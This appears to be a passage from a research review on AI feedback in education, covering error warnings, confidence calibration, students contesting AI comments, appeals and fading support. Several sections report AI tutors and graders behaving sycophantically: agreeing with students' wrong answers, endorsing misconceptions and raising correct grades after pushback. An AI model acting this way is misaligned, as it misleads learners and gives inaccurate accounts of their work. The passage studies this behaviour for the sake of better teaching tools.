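Nagashima and colleagues tested a general warning at a secondary school in Tokyo in autumn 2025. The analysis covers 252 seventh-graders, aged 12 and 13, who practised solving systems of linear equations with a tutoring program. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them hints and feedback. Twelve randomly chosen students in each of seven classes read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others read only, "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!" Each message popped up whenever the program introduced a new method, three times in all. The comparison therefore separates the effect of mentioning mistakes from the effect of a pop-up telling students to pay attention.

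The researchers had written all of Maddox's messages in advance, without errors, so the program behaved the same way for everyone. Students who had read the warning asked for 1.09 hints per problem-solving step, compared with 0.75 for the others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many errors they made or how long they spent on each step.

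Nagashima and colleagues suggest that students may have asked for more hints because they questioned one and wanted another to clarify it, or because the warning made them more aware of their own uncertainty. They also note that asking for many hints can be a way to avoid thinking. Asking Maddox for another hint is also a poor way to check the first, so a student who believed the warning would have done better to consult a textbook or the teacher.

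The study doesn't show whether the extra hints helped anyone learn. It included a test before and after, but many students missed the second one because of class cancellations, and Nagashima and colleagues did not report the scores. The experiment also couldn't show whether a warning helps students catch errors, because there were no errors to catch.

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested reminders on a tutor that did give bad advice, though this was unplanned. In March and April 2024, 199 students on a Canadian university's database course completed an assignment with an optional chatbot built on GPT-4, which 188 of them used. They first answered a hard question with several possible correct options on their own, then could revise their answer with the chatbot's help. For a randomly chosen group, the chatbot ended its replies with a reminder such as "Remember to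 double-check your analysis for accuracy."

The chatbot handled the question poorly. Bo and colleagues think it tended to agree with whatever answer students suggested, for instance when they asked whether option C was correct. After using it, students scored on average 0.10 lower on a question worth one mark, yet their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Students who got reminders lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Students with reminders also wrote longer messages to the chatbot, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they took more care to explain their thinking.

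Bo and colleagues recommend such reminders as an easy way to reduce over-reliance. The result supports this only for a tutor that is often wrong. Anything that made students follow the advice less would have protected their scores on this question, but it might have lowered them on a question the chatbot handled well. The reminders came with every reply, good or bad, so they didn't help students decide which replies to doubt. Bo and colleagues also expect the effect to wear off over time.

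The same experiment tested whether disclosing a tutor's purpose helps students. Before using the chatbot, students read its full instructions, a short summary of its goals and restrictions, or an unrelated text. Neither disclosure improved scores. Compared with students who read the unrelated text, those who read the full instructions gained less unwarranted confidence in their answers and were less likely to paste the question into the chatbot unchanged.

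But disclosure also raised expectations that the chatbot then failed to meet. Students' ratings of how helpful it would be rose by 0.36 points after they read about its goals, compared with 0.03 after the unrelated text. Once they had used it, the ratings fell by 1.28 and 0.83 points respectively. The goals described what the chatbot should do, but students wanted to know how well it did. Several asked for accuracy statistics, and one wrote that "a % confidence in its answer would be nice." Others did not want to have to check its answers at all. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would count against the chatbot and not the student.

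Research outside education gives further reason to expect little from general notices, and one likely problem is repetition. According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), AI systems often attach the same standard disclaimer to many kinds of answer, which may leave people poorly protected when the stakes are high. A student who sees the same notice under a comment about a comma and then under one about the whole argument has little reason to read it the second time.

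More detailed warnings may change opinions without changing behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on AI that flatters its users. A label that only disclosed the use of AI made no difference. Labels that described the flattery and its effects changed how people saw the system, but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. One suggested explanation is that people accept that a bias exists but think it affects others. Another is that a warning makes people feel they understand the system, which can lead them to rely on it more. The study concerned flattery rather than factual mistakes, so its results may not apply to notices about errors.

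### Shorter and less certain answers

A chatbot's answers can also include statements of uncertainty. Li and colleagues had earlier found that learners missed most of the errors planted in a statistics chatbot's answers. In 2026, they tested one version of a teaching chatbot that gave shorter answers and another that included a statement of uncertainty in every answer. The study was a quasi-experiment, so differences between the groups of learners may explain part of the results.

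Shorter answers made learners better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to use other resources more. This makes sense because a fallacy is visible in the answer itself. If a chatbot argues that tablets must have raised a school's exam scores because the scores rose after the school bought them, a student can find the faulty step without looking anything up, and can find it more easily in two sentences than in twelve. A wrong formula looks just as sound in a short answer as in a long one, and to catch it the student has to know the right formula or look it up.

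Students may also take a long answer as a sign of knowledge. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found that longer answers from the older models it examined tended to come with more uncertainty, measured from the probabilities the models gave to possible next words. Much of the increase appeared in answers only a few words long, so the finding may not apply to a paragraph of feedback. Asking a model to be brief also doesn't make its answer more likely to be right.

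Shortening feedback on essays can also make it harder for students to check. A comment cut down to "This claim needs a source" no longer quotes the sentence or states the criterion. Developers would do better to keep both and cut general remarks about good writing.

In Li and colleagues' study, learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Constant uncertainty doesn't help learners tell right answers from wrong ones, so they may have accepted fewer right ones too. Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot. Learners who stop using it avoid its errors, but they learn more only if they do something useful instead, such as reading the textbook.

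How an AI words its doubt also matters. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of expressing doubt in answers from a fictional AI search engine, in an experiment with 404 people. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" made people agree with the answers less often and raised people's own accuracy. This seems to be because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A student might take the impersonal version to mean that the subject is unsettled, rather than that the AI may be wrong.

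### What people make of a confidence label

A varying signal could be a percentage or a label such as "low confidence" beside each comment. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw an incorrect one. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct.

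People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a sign of low confidence rated it at 3.62. The same participants also rated correct answers at 3.77 on average and incorrect ones at 3.62. The labels therefore changed ratings only slightly, but by as much as the answer's correctness did. Because people had little else to judge by, an accurate label could add useful information, and a misleading one could cancel out what they had noticed for themselves. The experiment measured opinions of a single screenshot, so the effect on what students do with a comment could be larger or smaller.

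People disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some of whom took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. A label such as "About 3 in 10 comments marked like this are wrong" would be harder to misread in these ways, but it could only be used if someone had measured the error rate.

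Even a signal that marks only the uncertain parts of an AI's output can make people too cautious. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of highlighting reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Kim and colleagues conclude from earlier work that only some kinds of information about uncertainty help people rely on AI appropriately.

### Whether an AI's stated confidence can be trusted

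The simplest source for a varying signal is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and the signal is only as accurate as that estimate. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give a probability that each answer was correct. It scored these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that guessed at random among four options and stated 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average.

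Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each scoring 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at random and giving honest probabilities for the guesses. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, which is unfortunate for schools because small models are the cheapest way to comment on thousands of answers.

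A model whose confidence reflects its accuracy well on one task may not do as well on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. By July, the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. On a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model averaged 97.9% confidence and got 97.1% right. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had tied for first in ConfidenceBench, averaged 97.8% confidence on that quiz and got only 84.3% right.

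Like students' trust, a model's stated confidence should be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong; matching its average accuracy is not enough. A model that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer is no more informative than a general notice. In the portrait study, even the July models were only about 8 to 12 percentage points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and they still gave some wrong answers with high confidence.

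The study closest to feedback on student work is *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026). It compared three ways of estimating the confidence of seven openly available models as they judged whether students' science answers met a rubric item. Asking a model to rate its own confidence worked best, but the ratings still differed from actual accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points for the larger models and 20 for the smaller ones.

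The ratings were also poor at distinguishing mistakes from correct judgements. When one correct and one incorrect judgement were compared at random, the larger models' confidence was higher for the correct one only about 61% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most confidence estimates were high whether the judgement was right or wrong. Across self-ratings and estimates based on word probabilities, 86% were above 0.8, although the models were right only about 70% to 78% of the time. Asking a model the same question five times did not solve the problem, because it gave the same verdict every time in about 90% of cases.

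For the 20 comments on the essay, a signal of roughly this quality might mark three of the five wrong comments and five of the 15 right ones. A student who rejected every marked comment would make 13 correct decisions, compared with 15 for accepting all 20. The student would do better to use the marks to decide which comments to check first. Checking the eight marked comments carefully could expose three errors, while checking eight at random would expose two on average.

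The leading models of late 2026 may rate their own comments more accurately than these graders did, but a school would have to test that on its own assignments. It would also have to test whether students use the ratings well, because none of the experiments described here gave students a signal that varied with the chance of error.

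## Letting students question and contest a comment

A student who doubts a comment can ask the AI what it means, ask why the AI made it, or argue that it is wrong. The AI can explain the meaning by restating the point more clearly, and the reason by giving the passage and criterion behind the comment, as a fixed rationale does. If the student objects, the AI needs to reconsider the comment, because the student may have information that the AI lacks, or may be mistaken.

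### One comment and several replies

Suppose the AI comments, "The evidence here is too limited," on a paragraph in the essay about free buses. The paragraph relies on one town's trial, so the comment could mean that one town is not enough, that the trial was too short, or that the student described it in too little detail. When the student asks which it means, the AI answers that a trial in one small town can't show what would happen in a city, and suggests adding a second case. The student then asks why, and the AI quotes the marking criterion, "Evidence is sufficient for the conclusion."

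The student then replies that the task sheet allows only the case in the course reading, and quotes the instruction. The AI did not have this instruction, so it should withdraw its suggestion of a second case. But the essay still moves from a small town to a city without justifying the comparison. The AI should keep that point and suggest a more cautious conclusion or a sentence on why the two places are comparable, since the task sheet allows both changes.

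The AI could also get this wrong in two ways. It might repeat that strong essays use several cases, and a student who accepted this would break the rules of the task. Or it might apologise and call the paragraph well supported, dropping its sound point about the city along with the bad suggestion. The student is less likely to notice the second mistake because they are being told the paragraph is good.

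If the student had written only "My teacher liked this paragraph", the AI should have kept the comment, since a teacher can like a paragraph whose evidence is thin. A useful test is whether the objection, if true, would make the comment wrong. But the AI often can't check whether the objection is true unless the student supplies the document.

Students can fairly often supply context that the AI lacked. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026), the share of students' responses noting that the AI had misread their essay or the task peaked at 19% on one assignment.

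### Whether dialogue beats a fixed explanation

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) compared dialogue with fixed explanations in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 400 American adults who could not yet set up a constraint equation, which expresses a limit such as the amount of fencing available. Everyone tried three problems and got feedback after each attempt. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides x and y, and one side has a 10-foot gap for a gate. The answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

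The researchers randomly assigned people to four kinds of feedback. One group saw only the correct equation. Another also got a generic explanation with a diagram. A third group got the generic explanation and, after an error, two or three sentences from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash about their mistake. For the fourth group, the same model acted as a Socratic tutor, withholding the answer and asking smaller questions that led towards it. If six replies did not produce a correct equation, the tutor gave the answer.

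| Average result | Correct answer only | Generic explanation | Personalised explanation | Socratic tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, practised skills | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| Test score, related skill not practised | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Test score, harder combined problem | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| Interest in the session, out of 6 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Frustration, out of 6 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
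| Practice time, minutes | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |

On the practised skills, people with the Socratic tutor scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the average of the two explanation groups, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). They had no advantage on the other questions. They found the tutoring more interesting, less frustrating and less draining, although it took nearly twice as long. Asher and colleagues had predicted that it would feel more burdensome and would not improve learning.

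The experiment gives only modest support to the idea that dialogue teaches more than a good fixed explanation. The researchers compared the tutor group with the two explanation groups combined. The tutor's lead over the generic explanation alone was about 6 points, which could easily be due to chance with around 100 people in each group. People who read the generic explanation also finished more than six minutes sooner, and nobody has tested whether spending that time on further problems would have taught them more than the tutor did.

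Personalised explanations did no better than generic ones, so the tutor's advantage probably did not come only from information about each person's mistake. The tutor also made people try again, broke the problem into parts and encouraged them, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these features.

One conversation shows what a fixed explanation can miss. A participant had answered x + 2y = 500 to the daycare problem. When the tutor asked how the gate affected the fencing, the participant explained, "we don't need that side so I removed one x". The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the whole side, and the participant found the right equation. Across the group, the tutor led participants to a correct answer after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). Those who corrected more of their errors this way did better on the test, but they may already have been better at the task.

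Feedback on an essay would be a harder test. The tutor had the right equation in its prompt, started every conversation and did not have to judge whether its comment was mistaken. The experiment therefore supports guiding people through their errors, but does not show whether letting students question a comment improves their learning.

### Conversation, trust and reliance

Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues conclude in *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance* (2024, first posted in 2023) that having a language model refine students' own solutions "fostered trust". In one of their two studies, 145 students on a database course did an assignment with a tutor built on GPT-3, now a very old model. Among students randomly assigned to solve a problem first and then refine their answer with the tutor, confidence in its ability to help rose by 1.04 points,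 compared with 0.80 for the others. The difference was well within the margin of error.

The second study, with 356 adults solving maths problems online, adds little support for the claim. Average trust in the model's responses fell from 4.36 to 3.49 out of 7 after people used it, and the researchers compared kinds of guidance only in exploratory analyses. Kumar and colleagues suspect that people had received bad advice, in which case the fall was reasonable. In the classroom, students who solved problems alone first scored slightly lower on the homework (57% against 61%) and about the same on the final exam (56% against 55%). Working alone first may still be good practice, but these studies are weak evidence that it builds trust.

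Asking an AI for its reasons can also make people accept more wrong advice. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got no explanations. Other groups could explore explanations on a dashboard, in a chat with set questions, or by questioning GPT-4 in their own words.

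When people had been right and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their own answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard, 23% with set questions and 11% with GPT-4. When the AI was right, people with set questions switched to its answer more often than those without explanations (60% against 35%). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

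The dashboard did nearly as much harm as the chat with set questions, so conversation itself may not be the problem. Only the GPT-4 version led to significantly more over-reliance than the dashboard. People who used the GPT-4 version also had the poorest grasp of which features of an application most influenced the AI. He and colleagues suggest that plausible, flexible answers create an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a system better than they do.

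Loan decisions are not a learning task, and participants could not look up whether an applicant would repay, whereas a student can compare the AI's answer with the essay. But if a student asks why the AI made a comment and gets three fluent paragraphs in reply, the student still has to trust the AI unless the reply points to something they can check.

### When the AI gives way to a wrong objection

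Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. In each test, a simulated student stated a misconception in a science, maths, computing or economics lesson, and the model replied as a tutor. The student then pushed back in one of three ways, and the researchers judged whether the tutor's next reply endorsed or blurred the misconception.

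| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced ideas that did not fit the lesson | 8% | 18% |
| Cited an authority, such as "my notes say I'm right" | 17% | 15% |
| Appealed to feelings, such as "please don't tell me I'm wrong" | 18% | 9% |

Each model gave way in about 14% of cases overall. The true rate may be higher, because the same two models did the first round of judging and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves and also checked 98 replies that the models had agreed to pass, overturning 10. If the same proportion of the unchecked passes were wrong, the overall rate would be above 20%. However, the exchanges were artificial, and the study did not test whether such replies harm learning.

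Kasneci and Kasneci consider the objection that firm correction can discourage students, so a softer reply may be good teaching. They accept that tutors should be tactful and follow a course's conventions, and count a reply as a failure only if it endorses or obscures the error. Feedback on coursework should also distinguish a course's conventions from mistakes. The Munich statistics students whose lecturers recommended the shorter chi-squared formula would have been right to cite their notes, and GPT-4 should have changed its explanation. If a student cites notes that contain a mistake, the feedback should not change to match them.

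Other studies support this. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that prompts imitating students substantially biased the accuracy of models' answers, and suggests that more capable models are less affected. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that sycophantic models mislead novices. Its most sycophantic chatbot had instructions to affirm people's beliefs about faulty code, even wrong ones, so the study provides evidence about the harm of such agreement but not about how common it is.

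Essay grades are easier to dispute than physics grades. *My Grade is Wrong!* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model correctly placed an essay at level 1, then raised it to level 2 after the student replied that the rubric was wrong and the essay's arguments were very strong.

They built a system called CAELF to make grading contestable without this weakness. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one inclined to praise and the other to criticise, exchange arguments about an essay. Another copy identifies which arguments contradict each other. A formal procedure then selects the largest set of arguments that are consistent with one another and can answer every attack from outside the set. The grade is based on this set. A student's objection starts another round and is added as another argument, so it should change the grade only if it defeats the arguments that support the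 grade.

The researchers tested this on 500 essays that human markers had graded on four criteria. A separate copy of ChatGPT played the student and objected to every grade, right or wrong. The table compares CAELF with GPT-4o used in the ordinary way.

| Criterion | Right grades kept: GPT-4o, CAELF | Wrong grades corrected: GPT-4o, CAELF |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the issue | 49%, 80% | 42%, 58% |
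| Using evidence | 48%, 92% | 14%, 39% |
| Taking a position | 62%, 88% | 31%, 51% |
| Drawing a conclusion | 29%, 76% | 23%, 23% |

GPT-4o was more likely to abandon a right grade on the evidence criterion than to correct a wrong one. CAELF kept far more right grades and corrected at least as many wrong ones. However, its accuracy after the objections was about the same on three criteria and fell from 76% to 63% on conclusions, so contesting every grade brought no general improvement. Objections would help more if students mainly contested wrong grades, but recognising those takes judgement that they are still learning.

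Some of the figures for GPT-4o are inconsistent. Its two rates for conclusions imply that about 28% of grades were right after the objection, but Hong and colleagues report 40%. Either would be a steep fall from 80%. The models are also old, and real students would object differently from ChatGPT. Most obviously, they would seldom complain that a grade is too high.

### Who asks

*When Do Undergraduate Students Prefer AI?* surveyed 93 undergraduates, of whom 76 wanted to ask follow-up questions about AI scores and feedback, and 67 wanted justifications based on the rubric. Eighty-eight wanted to be able to opt in or out of AI grading, and 69 wanted a person to review the AI's scores and feedback. For a paper with a right of appeal, 50 still preferred a human to provide both the score and the comments. The survey measured preferences and did not test whether any of these features would improve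 students' work or their judgement of feedback.

When students can question an AI tool, many make little use of the chance. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial by Oreopoulos and Low of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education organisation Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. Nearly every student tried it, but the typical student used it in only 17% of sessions that included mistakes. About one message in seven asked a mathematical question or showed any reasoning. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

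Older students may ask more. In the database course that Kumar and colleagues studied, 138 of the 145 students used the tutor, and 54% of the first messages asked for clarification of a concept or part of the assignment. Another 28% copied the assignment question word for word. *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (2026), a set of case studies in schools, describes pupils asking about comments they did not understand and how to strengthen particular sentences. They also asked for synonyms and titles, which is asking for help with the writing, not about the feedback.

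Disputing a comment takes more than asking what it means, because the student has to suspect that it is wrong. The students who most need to object are often the least able to, as with the statistics learners who missed most of their chatbot's errors. Students also need the confidence to object, and they may find it easier to challenge AI than a teacher. Swanson (2026), an engineering teacher who used AI to draft grades, reports in *I Built an AI Grading Tool* that students will challenge the AI "long before" they challenge him. This is one teacher's impression, but it fits the large survey in which students said that asking a teacher felt riskier than asking AI.

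A tutor that starts the conversation, as in the fencing experiment, reaches students who would not have asked questions. Before suggesting a change to an essay, the software could prompt the student to explain what they meant. This would bring out missing context without requiring the student to challenge a comment, but the experiment did not test it.

### When a dispute should go to a teacher

A high success rate for appeals is hard to interpret when an AI decides appeals against its own marks. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes a Turkish programming course in which language models marked about 850 quiz and exam papers. Students could object through an online form, and a language model reviewed each objection together with the question, the rubric, the answer and the first assessment. Of 185 appeals,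 137 (74%) changed the grade. The average grade in the appealed cases rose from 22 to 34 out of 100.

Many of the original marks may have been wrong, as students complained, for example, of getting no credit for partly correct answers. But the models may also have changed correct marks because students objected, and no independent marker checked the new grades. Even with the chance to appeal, none of the 49 students who answered a survey at the end of the semester expressed confidence that the system was fair, and 43 opposed its further use, though 22 found the feedback helpful.

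An AI can reasonably handle requests for clarification, and disputes that a document or a test can settle. If a student says that the source is in the next sentence, or that the code passes the example, the student and the AI can both check. A teacher should decide when the answer depends on what the course expects. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes several such cases in marking mathematical proofs. The model took off marks for skipped steps that the course allowed, and for approaches that differed from the instructor's solution. It also often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the teaching assistants did. Two groups of assistants agreed with each other on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, while the model agreed with them only 67% and 63% of the time.

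A teacher should also decide any dispute about a mark that counts. Swanson and a school administrator agreed that a teacher should re-grade contested work by hand. Most of the errors students have brought to Swanson came from screenshots that cut off part of the page or writing too faint for the software to read, and he restored the points after seeing the work. A teacher need not settle every disagreement about a practice draft, but if the student and the AI still disagree after one exchange, further argument is likely to add pressure rather than information.

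The teacher should judge the disputed passage before looking at the AI's mark, since the Greek teachers who first saw a wrong score corrected only part of the error. Appeals help only the students who make them, so when a teacher upholds one, it is worth checking everyone's answers to the same question. Errors can cluster on a few questions, as they did in the Munich statistics exam.

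## Withdrawing AI support as students become able to work alone

Students who get accurate comments and know how to question them may still have to write an exam essay without help. Support is a scaffold when it is temporary and lets a learner do a task they could not yet do alone. Fading means withdrawing that support step by step as the learner becomes able to work without it. An ordinary chatbot doesn't fade its support, and will correct a student's twentieth essay as fully as the first.

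### Why help should shrink

Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced the idea of scaffolding in 1976, in a study of a tutor helping children aged three to five build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The working rule from this research is to give more help after a failure and less after a success. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe an earlier study by Wood and Middleton, in which young children learned most about assembling a puzzle from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors mostly showed the child how to assemble the whole puzzle and then asked the child to do the same, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". A chatbot that returns a rewritten draft gives similar help, although the cover-letter experiment by Lira and colleagues suggests that adults can learn from a finished example.

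*LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026), which describes a training system for adults at work, draws on Pea's argument that a scaffold differs from a tool people go on using because it is withdrawn. Teachers may let students keep some tools, such as a spelling checker. They need to gradually withdraw only the help that replaces something the course is supposed to teach.

In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven called the problem of how much help to give students the "assistance dilemma". Students don't practise with too much help and get stuck with too little. According to *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), their view is that neither more nor less help is better in general.

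The right amount of support depends partly on what the student already knows. Kalyuga and others found that guidance useful to novices can hinder more able learners, which they call the expertise reversal effect. For example, a student who has never cited a source needs to be told why figures require one, but a student who already knows this has to read the explanation and match it to what they know, which takes attention away from the essay.

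*From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, 2000) proposed moving from full help to none by removing the steps of a worked example one at a time. For 5/6 − 1/3, the first example might show every step: rewrite 1/3 as 2/6, subtract to get 3/6, and simplify to 1/2. The next problem leaves the simplifying to the student, the one after leaves the subtraction too, and the last gives only the question. LearnLab, an American research centre on learning, lists other kinds of help that teachers can reduce gradually. Feedback can be immediate at first and delayed later, for instance until the student has finished a whole draft.

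### A sequence for comments on writing

In the earlier example, a chatbot changed "less cars would enter the centre" to "fewer cars", but the student might still write "less buses" in the next essay. The table shows how help with "less" and "fewer" could fade over several essays.

| Stage | What the student gets |
|---|---|
| Full correction | "Write 'fewer cars'. Use 'fewer' with things you can count and 'less' with things you can't." |
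| Located hint | "Look again at 'less' in your second sentence." |
| Question | "Does this paragraph use 'less' with anything you can count?" |
| Own check before any comment | The student checks every "less" and "fewer" in the draft, and the AI then comments on what the student missed. |
| No help | The student revises alone, and a teacher reads the result. |

At each stage, the student takes over more of the work. With a hint that shows where the mistake is, they have to remember the rule. With a question, they also have to find the mistake. When they check the draft first, they also have to think to look for it. Even with the full correction, the student has tried to write the sentence before seeing the answer.

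One student can be at different stages for different skills. For example, they may need no help with grammar but full corrections on the use of evidence. A student who already knows a rule can skip the early stages. For an argument, the full correction might be a model paragraph on another topic, so that the student still has to write their own. None of the studies described here tested this whole sequence on writing.

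### When to move to the next stage

A teacher could reduce AI support for the whole class by one stage with each essay. A fixed schedule needs no data, and students know what to expect. But some would lose the corrections before they had learned the rule, while others would keep getting corrections they no longer needed. Software could instead move each student on after enough correct work, which requires good evidence of what the student can do. It could also let students choose when to move on, which requires them to judge their own ability accurately.

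Experiments with older tutoring software favour withdrawing support according to each student's performance rather than on a fixed schedule. They used Cognitive Tutors, programs that give students hints and feedback on each step of a problem. In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues added worked examples to one of these programs and gradually faded them, leaving more steps for students to solve. Students reached a comparable level of skill in less time. Salden, Aleven and Schwonke (2010), in *The expertise reversal effect and worked examples in tutored problem solving*, then compared the standard program with two versions that faded examples, one in a fixed order and one according to each student's progress. Students using the last version did best on delayed tests, both in a laboratory and in a classroom.

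Similarly, high school students learning about electrical circuits did better on later tests, without needing more time, when they took on another step only after solving the previous one correctly rather than on a fixed schedule. In both subjects, a program can check each step against a correct answer, which gives a clearer signal than comments on essays usually do.

### Estimating what a student can do alone

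Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson developed for Cognitive Tutors in the 1990s, turns a series of right and wrong answers into an estimate of mastery. It uses four numbers:

- P is the current estimate of the chance that the student has mastered the skill.
- Slip is the chance that a student who has mastered it gets an answer wrong anyway.
- Guess is the chance that a student who has not mastered it gets an answer right.
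- Learning is the chance that a student who has not mastered it does so during one exercise.

After each answer, the software first revises P in the light of the result:

**If the answer was right:** revised P = P × (1 − slip) ÷ [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

**If the answer was wrong:** revised P = P × slip ÷ [P × slip + (1 − P) × (1 − guess)]

It then adds the chance that the student learned the skill from the exercise:

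**New P** = revised P + (1 − revised P) × learning

Suppose the skill is choosing between "less" and "fewer", and each choice the student makes in a draft counts as one answer. The student starts with a 0.40 chance of mastery, and slip is 0.1, guess 0.2 and learning 0.15. After one correct unaided choice, the revised P is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75. Accounting for the chance of learning raises it to about 0.79. A second correct choice raises it to about 0.95, a level at which tutoring programs often treat a skill as mastered.

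Now suppose the student has AI help, and with that help someone who doesn't know the rule still gets 70% of choices right. With a guess rate of 0.7, one correct choice raises the estimate only to about 0.54. The student would need eight correct choices in a row to pass 0.95, compared with two when working alone.

Even 0.54 may be too high. The correct answer raises the estimate only from 0.40 to 0.46, and the rest of the increase comes from assuming that the student has a 15% chance of learning the rule from each exercise. A student who clicks "accept" on a correction may be much less likely to learn it. Software that counts accepted corrections as successes will therefore withdraw help too early.

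Marking errors also weaken the evidence. The version of the Illinois grader that students judged harshly marked 10% of correct answers as wrong and 15% of incorrect answers as right. At those error rates, one unaided answer marked right would raise the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.70 instead of 0.79.

These numbers are illustrative, and a school would have to estimate its own from students' work. An essay also gives the software little evidence of what a student can do. It might contain only two or three choices between "less" and "fewer", and a student who is unsure can avoid the problem by writing "not as many". Judging whether a student can build an argument is even harder, because no single sentence is right or wrong.

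The best evidence that a student is ready for less AI support is usually the draft they write before seeing any comments. If the first draft of a new essay has no mistakes of a certain kind, the student probably no longer needs help with it, unless they used another chatbot to write the draft. A clean second draft is much weaker evidence, because the student has just read the corrections.

### Removing prompts from peer reviewers

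*Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment on what happens when AI help stops. In 10 courses, 1,625 students reviewed learning materials that other students had written. Software checked each review and prompted the student to improve it if it was too general or lacked detail. The experiment took place in 2020, before ChatGPT, and the software used written rules and measures of text similarity.

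All students got the prompts for four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups for another four weeks, and the groups wrote 11,243 reviews in total, according to PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it*.

| Support in the second four weeks | Quality of reviews |
|---|---|
| AI prompts, as before | The standard for comparison |
| None | Worse: more often flagged for revision, more like the student's earlier reviews, less relevant and shorter |
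| A checklist for monitoring one's own work | Worse than with AI prompts |
| AI prompts and the checklist | Highest on average, but not significantly better than with prompts alone |

Students without any support did not spend significantly less time on their reviews, so rushing probably does not fully explain the drop in quality. Darvishi and colleagues write that strategies like the checklist could help fill the gap left by the AI, but PsyPost describes the reviews written with a checklist as similarly poor to those written without support.

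Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students tended to rely on the AI instead of learning from it. The experiment shows that four weeks of prompts did not teach students to write equally good reviews without them. But every student had prompts at the start, so there was no comparison group that had never used them. The students who lost the prompts may have been better or worse reviewers than before the course.

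The measures of quality also favoured the students who kept the prompts. One measure was how similar each review was to the student's earlier ones. The software made the same comparison, so students with prompts had a chance to fix some of the faults that the researchers counted.

The help also stopped all at once, so the experiment tested sudden withdrawal, not fading. A more gradual version might have made the prompts less specific or shown them only on every third review. The checklist resembles the fourth stage of the writing sequence, in which students check their own work, but students moved to it straight from full prompts.

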